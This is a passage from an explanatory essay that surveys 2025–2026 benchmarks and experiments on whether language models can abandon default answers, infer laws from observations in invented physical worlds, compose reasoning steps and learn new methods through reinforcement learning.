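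A critic can say that these are ordinary constraint puzzles. The prompt rules out the default by stating that the rearrangement is not the do-nothing map, and the rest of the seed puzzle takes a few lines of deduction. In the earlier version of the paper, Shi and colleagues report that a simple program solves each of the six smaller original chains in at most 2.1 seconds by listing and checking every completion. They reply that they are measuring whether a model abandons its own default answer, not whether the puzzle is hard.

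That reply is only partly convincing, because each call starts a new conversation. The model answers one question without the requirements and a different question with them, so it never gives the default answer and then abandons it. Similarly, someone who says "seven" when asked for a number, and "eight" when asked for an even number, has not overcome an attachment to seven.

The result is also compatible with most of Zahavy's position. He already grants that a model could plausibly derive general relativity from the right assumptions, and here the experimenters supply the assumptions. They label this kind of test Tier 1, and on the four-task scale it measures overriding rather than inventing. No one has run a Tier 2 test, in which the solver would have to generate the constraints from an anomaly and invent the kind of object that could satisfy them.

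The experiment does count against a prediction that Shi and colleagues attribute to Zahavy, that a model in this position will patch the default instead of abandoning it. The four online models never returned the default in 248 constrained answers. If language models can't invent new frameworks, the reason is probably not that they can't drop a default once told it is ruled out.

Models find a default answer harder to abandon when they have to notice the conflict themselves. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about getting a car to a nearby car wash, where the usual advice to walk short distances doesn't work. Models averaged 40% accuracy on such questions, even though they know that washing a car requires the car. Memorized solutions add to the difficulty. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers, and more often than not the models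 repeated the stock solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found a related error in nine models given plain questions worded like riddles. On average, they looked for a nonexistent trick 49.7% of the time, although Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly took the questions literally. By comparison, six newer models succeeded in 2,978 of 4,032 attempts on *DeFAb* (2026), the benchmark that Shi and colleagues consider closest to theirs.

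Einstein's situation was closer to the car wash than to the seed puzzle. Every physicist had learned Newton's theory as the answer, and no one had given Einstein a list of requirements for its replacement. The invented words in the seed puzzle keep a model from recalling the solution, but they also leave it with no familiar theory to abandon.

### The steps that remain unmeasured

A small change to the seed puzzle illustrates the prediction step. If *B* may have four elements instead of three, two structures satisfy every requirement. One is the earlier set {*u*, *v*, *w*}, and the other adds an element that *t* leaves unchanged and that the visible data never reach. The solver cannot tell which is right. Shi and colleagues then define a larger world, hidden from the solver, whose recorded values fit only the four-element structure. They compare this case with Nordström's theory of gravity,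 which met every constraint available in 1913 but turned out to be wrong.

For accumulation, the solver first commits to one of the two structures and then receives a new set *D*, with an arrow into *B*. This arrow must match the elements of *D* one-to-one with the elements that *t* leaves in place, and *D* may have at most one element. The three-element structure can meet both conditions because *t* leaves one of its elements in place, but the four-element structure can't because *t* leaves two. Simplicity therefore doesn't indicate which structure will turn out to be correct, since the larger one is correct in the prediction example and the smaller one is correct here.

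Further constraints never bring back a completion that earlier ones excluded, so a solver that chose the four-element structure can't save it by collecting more evidence and has to withdraw it. The experiment that Shi and colleagues propose would record whether a model withdraws the structure when *D* arrives or keeps the surplus element and breaks a rule. This would test abandoning a default better than the experiment they ran, because the model would have to give up an answer it had already used.

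## Tests of forming hypotheses in unfamiliar worlds

In the Kan-extension experiment, the prompt told each model the conditions the answer had to satisfy. Other researchers give a model only observations and ask it to propose the rule behind them. They often invent the world the observations describe, so that the model can't recall the explanation. Most of the language models in these tests date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the models released in the autumn.

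### Choosing an explanation and producing one

Salimi and colleagues used DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases, to compare how well eleven models choose diagnoses from a list with how well they generate their own. When GPT-5.4 ranked a list of possible diagnoses, it put the right disease in its top three 98.7% of the time. When it had to name three diseases without a list, it included the right one only 63.0% of the time. Every model's accuracy was at least 35 percentage points lower without the list.

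Some of that loss comes from the format, because a model can guess correctly from a list, and without the list, a strict judge decided whether the model had named the same disease as the answer key. But a gap this large, in all eleven models, is good evidence that high scores at choosing from a list overstate how well a model can come up with explanations.

Results on the other benchmarks are less clear. In two, the model has to supply a fact missing from a small system of rules. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on one and 21.5% on the other. In the second, several facts could often fill the gap, but the answer key may list only one. Choosing an answer can also be hard when the clues are spread over a long story. On a set of murder mysteries, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for people.

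Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies. Median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The first two figures fit Zahavy's view of what language models are good at. The induction figure doesn't, since he counts induction among their strengths, but he means statistical learning during training, while these studies asked models to infer a rule from a few examples in a prompt. The studies also used different datasets for each kind of reasoning, so the medians partly reflect how hard the datasets were.

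### Explanations that fit the facts but miss the pattern

A set of observations usually has many possible explanations, some much better than others. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) introduces InAbHyD, a benchmark that scores how good a model's explanations are. Each puzzle describes a tree of categories with invented names such as "wumpus" and gives each category's members and properties. A program hides some of these facts and generates observations that follow from them. The model must propose hypotheses that explain every observation.

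Sun and Saparov illustrate the scoring with real animals. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. The explanation of the observations uses each fact three times. A model might get the first two facts right but replace the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", then add an unnecessary "all cats are hairy". Its five hypotheses would still explain every observation, so they would count towards what Sun and Saparov call weak accuracy, but not towards strong accuracy, which requires the original three.

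A third measure, quality, compares how much work the average hypothesis does in the model's set $H$ and in the simplest set $H^*$:

$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)},$$

where $n(h)$ is the number of times hypothesis $h$ is used in explaining the observations. If the set leaves any observation unexplained, its quality is zero. In the example, the five hypotheses are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2. The average for the simplest set is 3, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

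On the easiest puzzles, which had one hidden fact and a tree one level deep, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden facts, adding a second level to the tree cut the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o from above 80% to below 50%. The average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, but a deeper tree has more levels at which to state a rule. At four levels, the models still explained all the observations in at least 20% of puzzles, but they rarely found the simplest explanation.

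Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and o3, often reached nearly perfect weak accuracy on shallow trees. Their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the trees got deeper. Common mistakes included reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats") and offering an observation as its own explanation. Extra training on such puzzles raised a small model's strong accuracy by 11 points on one-level trees but only 1.5 points on four-level trees.

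The gap between weak and strong accuracy is relevant to Zahavy's concern that a model would patch Newton's theory instead of replacing it. A model that writes separate rules for rats and squirrels has made such a patch. But the puzzle supplies the category "rodents", so the model already had what it needed to state the more general rule. InAbHyD therefore tests generating hypotheses from the categories provided, and a perfect score would not show that a model could introduce a category of its own.

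### A world in which force sets speed

Neither the seed puzzle nor InAbHyD gives a model a familiar theory to abandon, but physics does. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026), Zhang asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the laws of three worlds from descriptions in everyday language.

In the first world, force equals mass times velocity ($F = mv$) instead of mass times acceleration ($F = ma$). The model never sees this rule. It receives twelve observations, three of which nearly determine the answer:

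- Pulling a block twice as hard moves it at exactly twice the pace.
- The same pull moves a block that is twice as heavy at half the pace.
- The block stops the instant the pull ends.

Pace is therefore proportional to the pull and inversely proportional to heaviness, so $v = F/m$ in suitable units. The same law covers falling. If a body's weight is $mg$, as in ordinary physics, then it falls at

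$$v = \frac{mg}{m} = g,$$

which is a constant speed that doesn't depend on its mass. Another observation confirms this, since a boulder and a pebble fall side by side without speeding up.

Each trial has four stages, and each stage runs in a new session that receives only the text of the model's earlier answers.

1. **Induction.** The model proposes the smallest set of rules that explains the observations.
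2. **Formulation.** It restates the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. **Prediction.** It applies them to new situations.
4. **Review.** It looks for errors in its earlier answers.

The predictions show which physics the model is using. Under a steady push, a block in the $F = mv$ world travels twice as far in twenty seconds as in ten, but under Newton's law it would travel four times as far. A stone dropped from a tower twice as tall takes twice as long to land in the $F = mv$ world, but only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) times as long under Newton's law.

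To pass a trial, a model had to pass the first three stages. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised and not repeat each other. Zhang ran five trials per model in each world.

| World | Trials passed | Failed first at induction | Failed first at formulation | Failed first at prediction | Failed only on organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F = mv$ | 6 of 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
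| Aristotelian mechanics | 6 of 15 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | not scored |

In the $F = mv$ world, Claude passed three trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one. GPT-5.5 had the right rules and predictions in all five of its trials and failed three only because its lists were repetitive or poorly connected. If the lists had not had to be well organised, the three models would have passed 9 of 15 trials instead of 6. Claude found the rules every time but twice dropped or distorted one when restating them.

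Gemini failed at induction in four trials. Zhang attributes this to Gemini returning to $F = ma$, but in three of the four, its predictions were marked correct for the $F = mv$ world. They would have been wrong if it had used $F = ma$. An answer also fails the induction stage if it contains a banned word such as "acceleration" or "friction", even in a sentence denying that friction exists. Gemini may therefore have failed some of these trials for using a banned word rather than for getting the physics wrong.

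### Aristotle's physics and a world that decays

The second world follows the physics of Aristotle, in which heavy things fall faster, smoke naturally rises and a cart stops because nobody is pushing it. GPT passed four trials, Claude two and Gemini none. The most common problem was that the rules included Newtonian ideas. For instance, Claude described some bodies as "denser", although density was a banned concept.

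These observations are also true of the real world, where an iron ball dropped through air lands before a dried pea. A model that explains them in Newtonian terms has broken its instructions, but its explanation isn't wrong. One of the expected answers also depends on knowing Aristotle. Claude failed a trial because it predicted that a feather in an airless chamber would fall straight down. The expected answer was that such a chamber cannot exist, which Aristotle believed but the twelve observations don't imply.

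In the third world, Decay World, every measured quantity loses 1% of its value each second, and friction and other ordinary causes are absent. Three of its ten observations contain numbers. The swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, sealed water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds, and a top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. The fraction that remains after each second is the same in all three cases:

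$$\left(\frac{3.7}{10}\right)^{1/100} \approx \left(\frac{319}{353}\right)^{1/10} \approx \left(\frac{60.5}{100}\right)^{1/50} \approx 0.99.$$

The closest thing to a unifying idea in the diagnostic is that a spring, a cup of water and a top share one rate. Eight of the fifteen trials failed at induction, and in four of those eight, the first thing missing was the idea of a single rate for everything.

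The models then made 60 numerical predictions and got 37 right. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size, usually because the model assumed that the decay applied to energy. A pendulum's energy is proportional to the square of its swing angle, so if energy loses 1% a second, the angle loses only about 0.5%. On that assumption, a 10-degree swing shrinks to 8.6 degrees after 30 seconds, but the correct answer in Decay World is 7.4 degrees.

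The score of 0 out of 15 makes the models look worse than these predictions do. If each numerical prediction has a 37-in-60 chance of being right, all four in a trial will be right only about 14% of the time. One of the four expected answers is also questionable. It is that the radius of a marble's path around a heavy sphere shrinks by 1% a second. Zhang says gravity otherwise works normally in this world, but under normal gravity a marble in a smaller orbit moves faster, so its radius and speed can't both shrink.

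On the four-task scale, the diagnostic tests generating, and models have to override their default of familiar physics to do it. Its rules leave almost no room for inventing. Models are prompted to use ordinary descriptive language and the words in the observations, and in Decay World, any rule that explains the decay by an unseen quantity fails automatically. This is a sensible way to catch models that fall back on energy. But many of the great leaps in physics introduced something unseen, such as atoms or fields, and a model that made such a leap here would fail the trial.

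### Judges and sample sizes

A Claude model and a GPT model separately judged every answer. If they disagreed on more than 25% of verdicts, a person settled the disputed ones. This happened in all three worlds. In the first round with Aristotle's physics, the judges disagreed on 22 of 60 verdicts, according to the experiment's code repository, dongzhang84's *PhysLit* (2026).

Neither judge was consistently better. When the judges disagreed about the content of the rules, the human reviewer sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 cases for Aristotle's physics, but in only 2 of 12 for the $F = mv$ world. In Decay World, 16 of the GPT judge's 18 disputed verdicts were based on a word that was missing from the answer or was not on the banned list. Human review corrected such errors only where the judges disagreed, so mistakes that both made would have gone uncorrected.

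The samples are too small to rank the models. With a standard 95% interval, Claude's three passes out of five in the $F = mv$ world are compatible with a true pass rate from 23% to 88%, and Gemini's one pass with a rate from 4% to 62%. Pooling the models gives an interval of 20% to 64% for a world with 6 passes out of 15, and 0% to 20% for Decay World. This is fairly good evidence that Decay World was harder for these models as a group. More trials would narrow the intervals, but every trial in a world uses the same observations and answer key, so a flaw in either would affect all of them.

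The review stage produced the most consistent result. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model reported that it had found no errors. Scientists need to recognize when a hypothesis has failed to make progress, but this result is only limited evidence that the model can't do so. The reviewing session received the model's earlier answers without the original observations, so it had little to check them against.

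### Accurate predictions without the law

A system may also predict a world well without finding the law that governs it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a 109-million-parameter neural network of the type that underlies language models. The network learned only from the coordinates of planets and their suns in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

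To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed what they call an inductive bias probe. The idea is that a learner's assumptions show in how it fills gaps when it has little data. Someone who thinks of an orbit in terms of masses, distances and velocities will use those quantities to guess the rest of a pattern. The probe has four steps:

1. Choose the quantities that determine what happens next. For an orbit these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state.
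2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100.
3. Train the network a little further on each dataset, and record its answers for cases it has not seen.
4. Compare these answers with those of a reference model that receives the state directly.

The network often gave different answers for orbits with similar states and similar answers for orbits with very different states. This suggests that it had not organised its knowledge around the state.

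Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the gravitational force between planet and sun. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that matched its predictions. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Instead, the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. When the program analysed the reference model, it recovered Newton's law.

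The comparison with the reference model may be unfair in one respect. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the reference model received. The network would have had to infer the mass from the planet's positions, but mass has almost no effect on a planet's orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall together. This can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas do not contain the distance $r$. The network could have learned that force weakens with distance without knowing any planet's mass.

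Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves. The researchers then gave them new tasks and checked whether they treated two games alike when both had led to the same board. The network of the kind used in language models scored 0.703 out of 1, no better than an untrained copy at 0.708, although other kinds of network did improve with training. The trained networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires.

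These results support Zahavy's point that a system with almost no error left gains little from finding a deeper law. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that he hopes the method can serve as a test bed, because a model that does well where scientists know the true laws would deserve more trust where they don't. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) then examined the cause of the failure, which was still unclear.

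These results are weaker evidence about general-purpose language models. The orbit network had no words for force or mass and could not write down a guess and test it. A language model has those words and can write down and test guesses, and Newton's law appears many times in its training data. A closer test would give a language model measurements from an invented world and let it write and run programs before proposing a law. Of these tests, the orbit experiment comes closest to testing invention, because force does not appear in the network's data, but that network also had the fewest means of inventing anything.

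### Learning a game by playing it

In all these tests, someone else has chosen the observations. The latest version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Zahavy treats as tests of abduction, lets the solver gather its own. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive" intelligence, while the third requires AI agents to adapt to unfamiliar environments as they act. Its 135 environments resemble simple video games. A player has to try things and see what happens, which is how Zahavy's January paper describes manipulative abduction.

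When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, models had nearly mastered its predecessor, but their first scores on the new benchmark were extremely low. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of games that is not fully public, against a human baseline of 100%. In Zhang's diagnostic, the same two models passed 11 of 20 trials in the first two worlds. They seem to have been much better at explaining observations that somebody had already selected than at working out what to observe.

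By the end of July, a system called Tycho had scored 100% on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a model that handles images and text plays the game and can have a second component write a program that simulates it. Tycho tests this program against evidence that could prove it wrong and uses the program to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, has to show that a proposed rule reproduces everything it has seen so far before making another move.

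The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because developers can study the public games while they build a system, and because Tycho's score reflects both the model and the system built around it. Separating these effects would require running Tycho on the less public games, with and without the simulation program.

Even so, Tycho's score counts against the idea that a world model has to come from outside the language model, from video or physical sensation. The system writes its world model in ordinary code, based on what it learned by acting. The task is still mostly generating, since a program can describe the rules of a small game with familiar ideas such as position, colour and movement. Testing is also easier than in physics, because a game shows the result of every move at once and a wrong rule can fail within seconds.

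## Can reasoning in steps reach methods that training did not show?

Tycho learned the rules of each game by writing a program, testing it and acting on the result, each of which is an ordinary step. A chain of ordinary steps might also lead a language model to a method that nobody has shown it. But the model must be able to combine steps reliably, and in 2023 there were good reasons to doubt that models could.

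### Composition and the birth date of Chopin's father

Suppose a model has learned that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. To say when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, it has to put the two facts together:

$$\text{birth date}\big(\text{father}(\text{Frédéric Chopin})\big).$$

Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* uses this example to explain why such compositional questions are hard for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, those layers must both identify the father and find his birth date. Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can't solve such tasks if it has too few parameters for the range of possible questions. In December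 2024, they proved that transformers with many layers also fail at certain complicated compositions.

Tests from 2023 were discouraging too. Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The team also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, including some that paired a two-digit number with a four-digit one. The trained model did very well on problems similar to those in its training, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one.

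Writing down the intermediate steps makes the task easier. Once the model has written "His father was Nicolas Chopin", it can read that name back and only has to recall one date. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a harder class of problems, because it turns one large problem into a series of small ones. The proof establishes what a transformer could do in principle, but whether a particular model does it depends on its training.

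Quanta Magazine points out that some compositional tasks will always be too complex for a given system. The same is true of any computer with limited memory, so this limit isn't specific to language models. In practice, models can also handle much more complex tasks than they used to. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave recent models 360 newly created planning tasks, which require finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best specialised planning program solved 234.

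### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that written reasoning only postpones the failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

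- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
- **Checkers Jumping.** Two rows of *n* checkers swap places along a line with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
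- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a required order.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Telling them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made almost no difference.

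Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The decisive objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into output limits, and that models sometimes stopped early, writing that this was to avoid a very long list. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

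The output limit can't explain the whole collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and reported that with eight disks the models usually made their first wrong move around move 40. A later retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), also found that models never ran out of tokens with up to eight disks.

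So the models did fail, but mainly at carrying out a known method. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out programs as answers because standard solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data, and a model that reproduces one may not understand it. By the same reasoning, a model that makes a mistake at move 40 may still know the method. River Crossing is better evidence for the sceptics, because the length of the answer does not explain the failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first error after about four.

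*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued from the Apple results that reasoning models still fail to reason reliably beyond their training examples. Later evidence supports a narrower conclusion. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by using many small model calls to choose one move at a time and taking votes on each move.

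Voting over repeated answers works only if the right move is usually the most common answer. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the winning strategy for Checkers Jumping, allowed no tools and requested each move separately. Most moves were easy, but on a few of them o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. On such moves, adding votes makes a wrong answer more likely to win. When o4-mini was made to look several moves ahead and its overlapping predictions were compared, it could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side instead of 11. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the individual model rather than the puzzle.

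The criticism that still applies to the models of 2026 is that, without tools, they can fail to follow a long procedure they have been given. The planning results make it hard to argue that they can't find a procedure themselves.

### Recombining methods and needing a new one

Solving a bigger Tower of Hanoi requires no new idea. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark that separates longer versions of a familiar problem from problems that need a different method. Its three categories are based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

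| Category | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a twelve-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the *n*-letter words that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters |

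Going through the cases (words with three c's, words with two, and so on) solves the practice problem in the last row, but this becomes impractical for the test problem as *n* grows. It is much easier to start with all $3^n$ words and subtract the ones that need too many copies of a letter. Only three words do, each a single letter repeated *n* times, so the answer is $3^n - 3$, or 240 for *n* = 5.

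A harder example asks for the solution of

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0.$$

The model has practised finding roots by trying likely fractions, but no fraction works here. Substituting $x = t - 2/t$ makes most of the terms cancel and leaves

$$t^5 - \frac{32}{t^5} = 4,$$

which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$. One solution is $t^5 = 8$, so $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4}$, or about 0.196. Once someone has suggested the substitution, the rest is school algebra.

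The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the practice problems. It improved a great deal on exploratory problems in some fields. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had practised and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. On compositional problems, it usually mastered both skills but typically gained only about 6 points when it had to combine them, and nothing on the polynomial divisors. On transformative problems, it stayed near zero in most settings. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. Before training, the model had scored 70% on transformative problems about finding the rank of a matrix. Training lowered that score by 30 points, apparently because practising one method had made the model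 less likely to try another.

A follow-up benchmark called DELTA repeated the test with computer programs. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model practised features such as gravity and moving boxes separately, then had to combine them. Its success rate on the combinations rose from almost zero to 60–70%. The researchers think this is because parts of programs can be joined together, while a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning. The success rate stayed near zero on transformative problems, such as those with starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

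More recent work suggests that composition is partly a separate skill. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models either on single operations or on sequences of them. A typical sequence, with positions counted from zero, starts with [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0, and inserts 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models trained on single operations improved little on sequences, but models trained on sequences improved on both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on long chains of problems only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Other researchers had taught composition to a model that knew only the separate skills, so it is still unclear how many two-part examples a model needs.

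Of these results, the transformative scores are the closest to Zahavy's claim, but they come from small models, so we can't infer from them how the leading models of 2026 would do. The methods are also new only relative to the practice problems. Mathematicians have known the substitution for the quintic since the eighteenth century, and it may well be in a larger model's training data. A high score would therefore show that a model can drop a method it has just practised, which we called overriding earlier, but would not by itself show that it can invent one.

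The distinction between compositional and transformative problems is also unclear. Counting every word and subtracting the exceptions combines two basic skills, but the hard part is seeing that the combination will work. Whether the method counts as new therefore depends on how finely one divides existing methods.

### Does reinforcement learning add methods or only favour existing ones?

If reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more frequent, then longer training won't produce a method that the model lacked at the start. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

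$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model solves problem A in half its attempts and problem B in 2% of them. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 95% of the time but never solves B.

| | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is much better when each model gets one attempt, but the original model is better when each gets 256, because it almost always finds a solution to B within that many attempts.

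Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. The researchers also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check for lucky guesses. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the original model had solved on one test, at least one chain of thought was sound. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, however, did extend what a model could solve.

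The usual training method, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem, helps explain this. It strengthens or weakens attempt *i*, whose score $r_i$ is 1 or 0, according to its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. If all four fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems most in need of a new method are therefore the ones that teach the model least.

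This problem can be avoided if failed attempts can earn partial credit. Sun and colleagues used Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They rewrote the game in a new programming language so that no model could have seen the solutions. In one group of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The untrained model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

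Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each factory passed, and it began to produce complete solutions, though at a rate under 1%. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. Almost nothing changed for about 450 training steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The same two-stage training failed on a harder group of puzzles, where the model earned some partial credit but never found a complete solution.

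This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make a model better at what it already does. The original model failed in all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. A defender of that view could reply that the rate was still above zero, which is hard to deny because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. But the same reply would apply to every possible discovery, so no experiment could count against the view. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts, and by that standard the Manufactoria model learned something new. The idea behind it is less new, since recognising a pattern in a sequence is a standard exercise in computer science.

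Cai and colleagues used another method to extend what models could solve. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because a teacher supplied the first solutions, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find new methods unaided, but it fits the earlier finding that a model can learn new methods from a stronger one.

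### When a chain of steps could reach a new premise

A million correct moves in Tower of Hanoi show that a system can combine steps, but every move follows from the rules in the prompt, so none adds a new premise. Such results are relevant to Zahavy's claim only if a series of smaller changes can lead to a premise like the equivalence principle, as parts of Einstein's route to it suggest.

The Manufactoria experiment adds the condition that something must indicate which unfinished attempts are worth continuing. A half-working factory passes some of its test cases, which somebody has to write beforehand. In physics, a half-right theory may score worse than the old one, as curved geometry at first scored worse on simplicity. None of these experiments tested whether a system would keep working on such a theory for long enough.

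## Models trained only on old texts

When a modern language model produces a good idea, the idea may have come from its training text, which includes many explanations of relativity, for example. A rediscovery test is meant to rule this out. Researchers train a model, called a historical model, only on texts written before a chosen date (its knowledge cutoff) and see whether it makes a discovery that people made soon afterwards.

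Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made general relativity the best-known target for such models. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover the theory, which Einstein completed in 1915. He regards this as a test of artificial general intelligence.

A model trained on texts up to 1911 could have read the equivalence principle, which Einstein stated in a 1907 review article. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved spacetime and find the equations, which would be remarkable. But it would not have made the step Zahavy cares about most, from experience to the equivalence principle. To test that step, the texts would have to stop at the end of 1906.

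### Rules for an Einstein Test

A protocol from May 2026, called the Einstein Test, describes how such an experiment should run:

1. The developers submit the design of their system and its training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it, leaving out everything later. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test.
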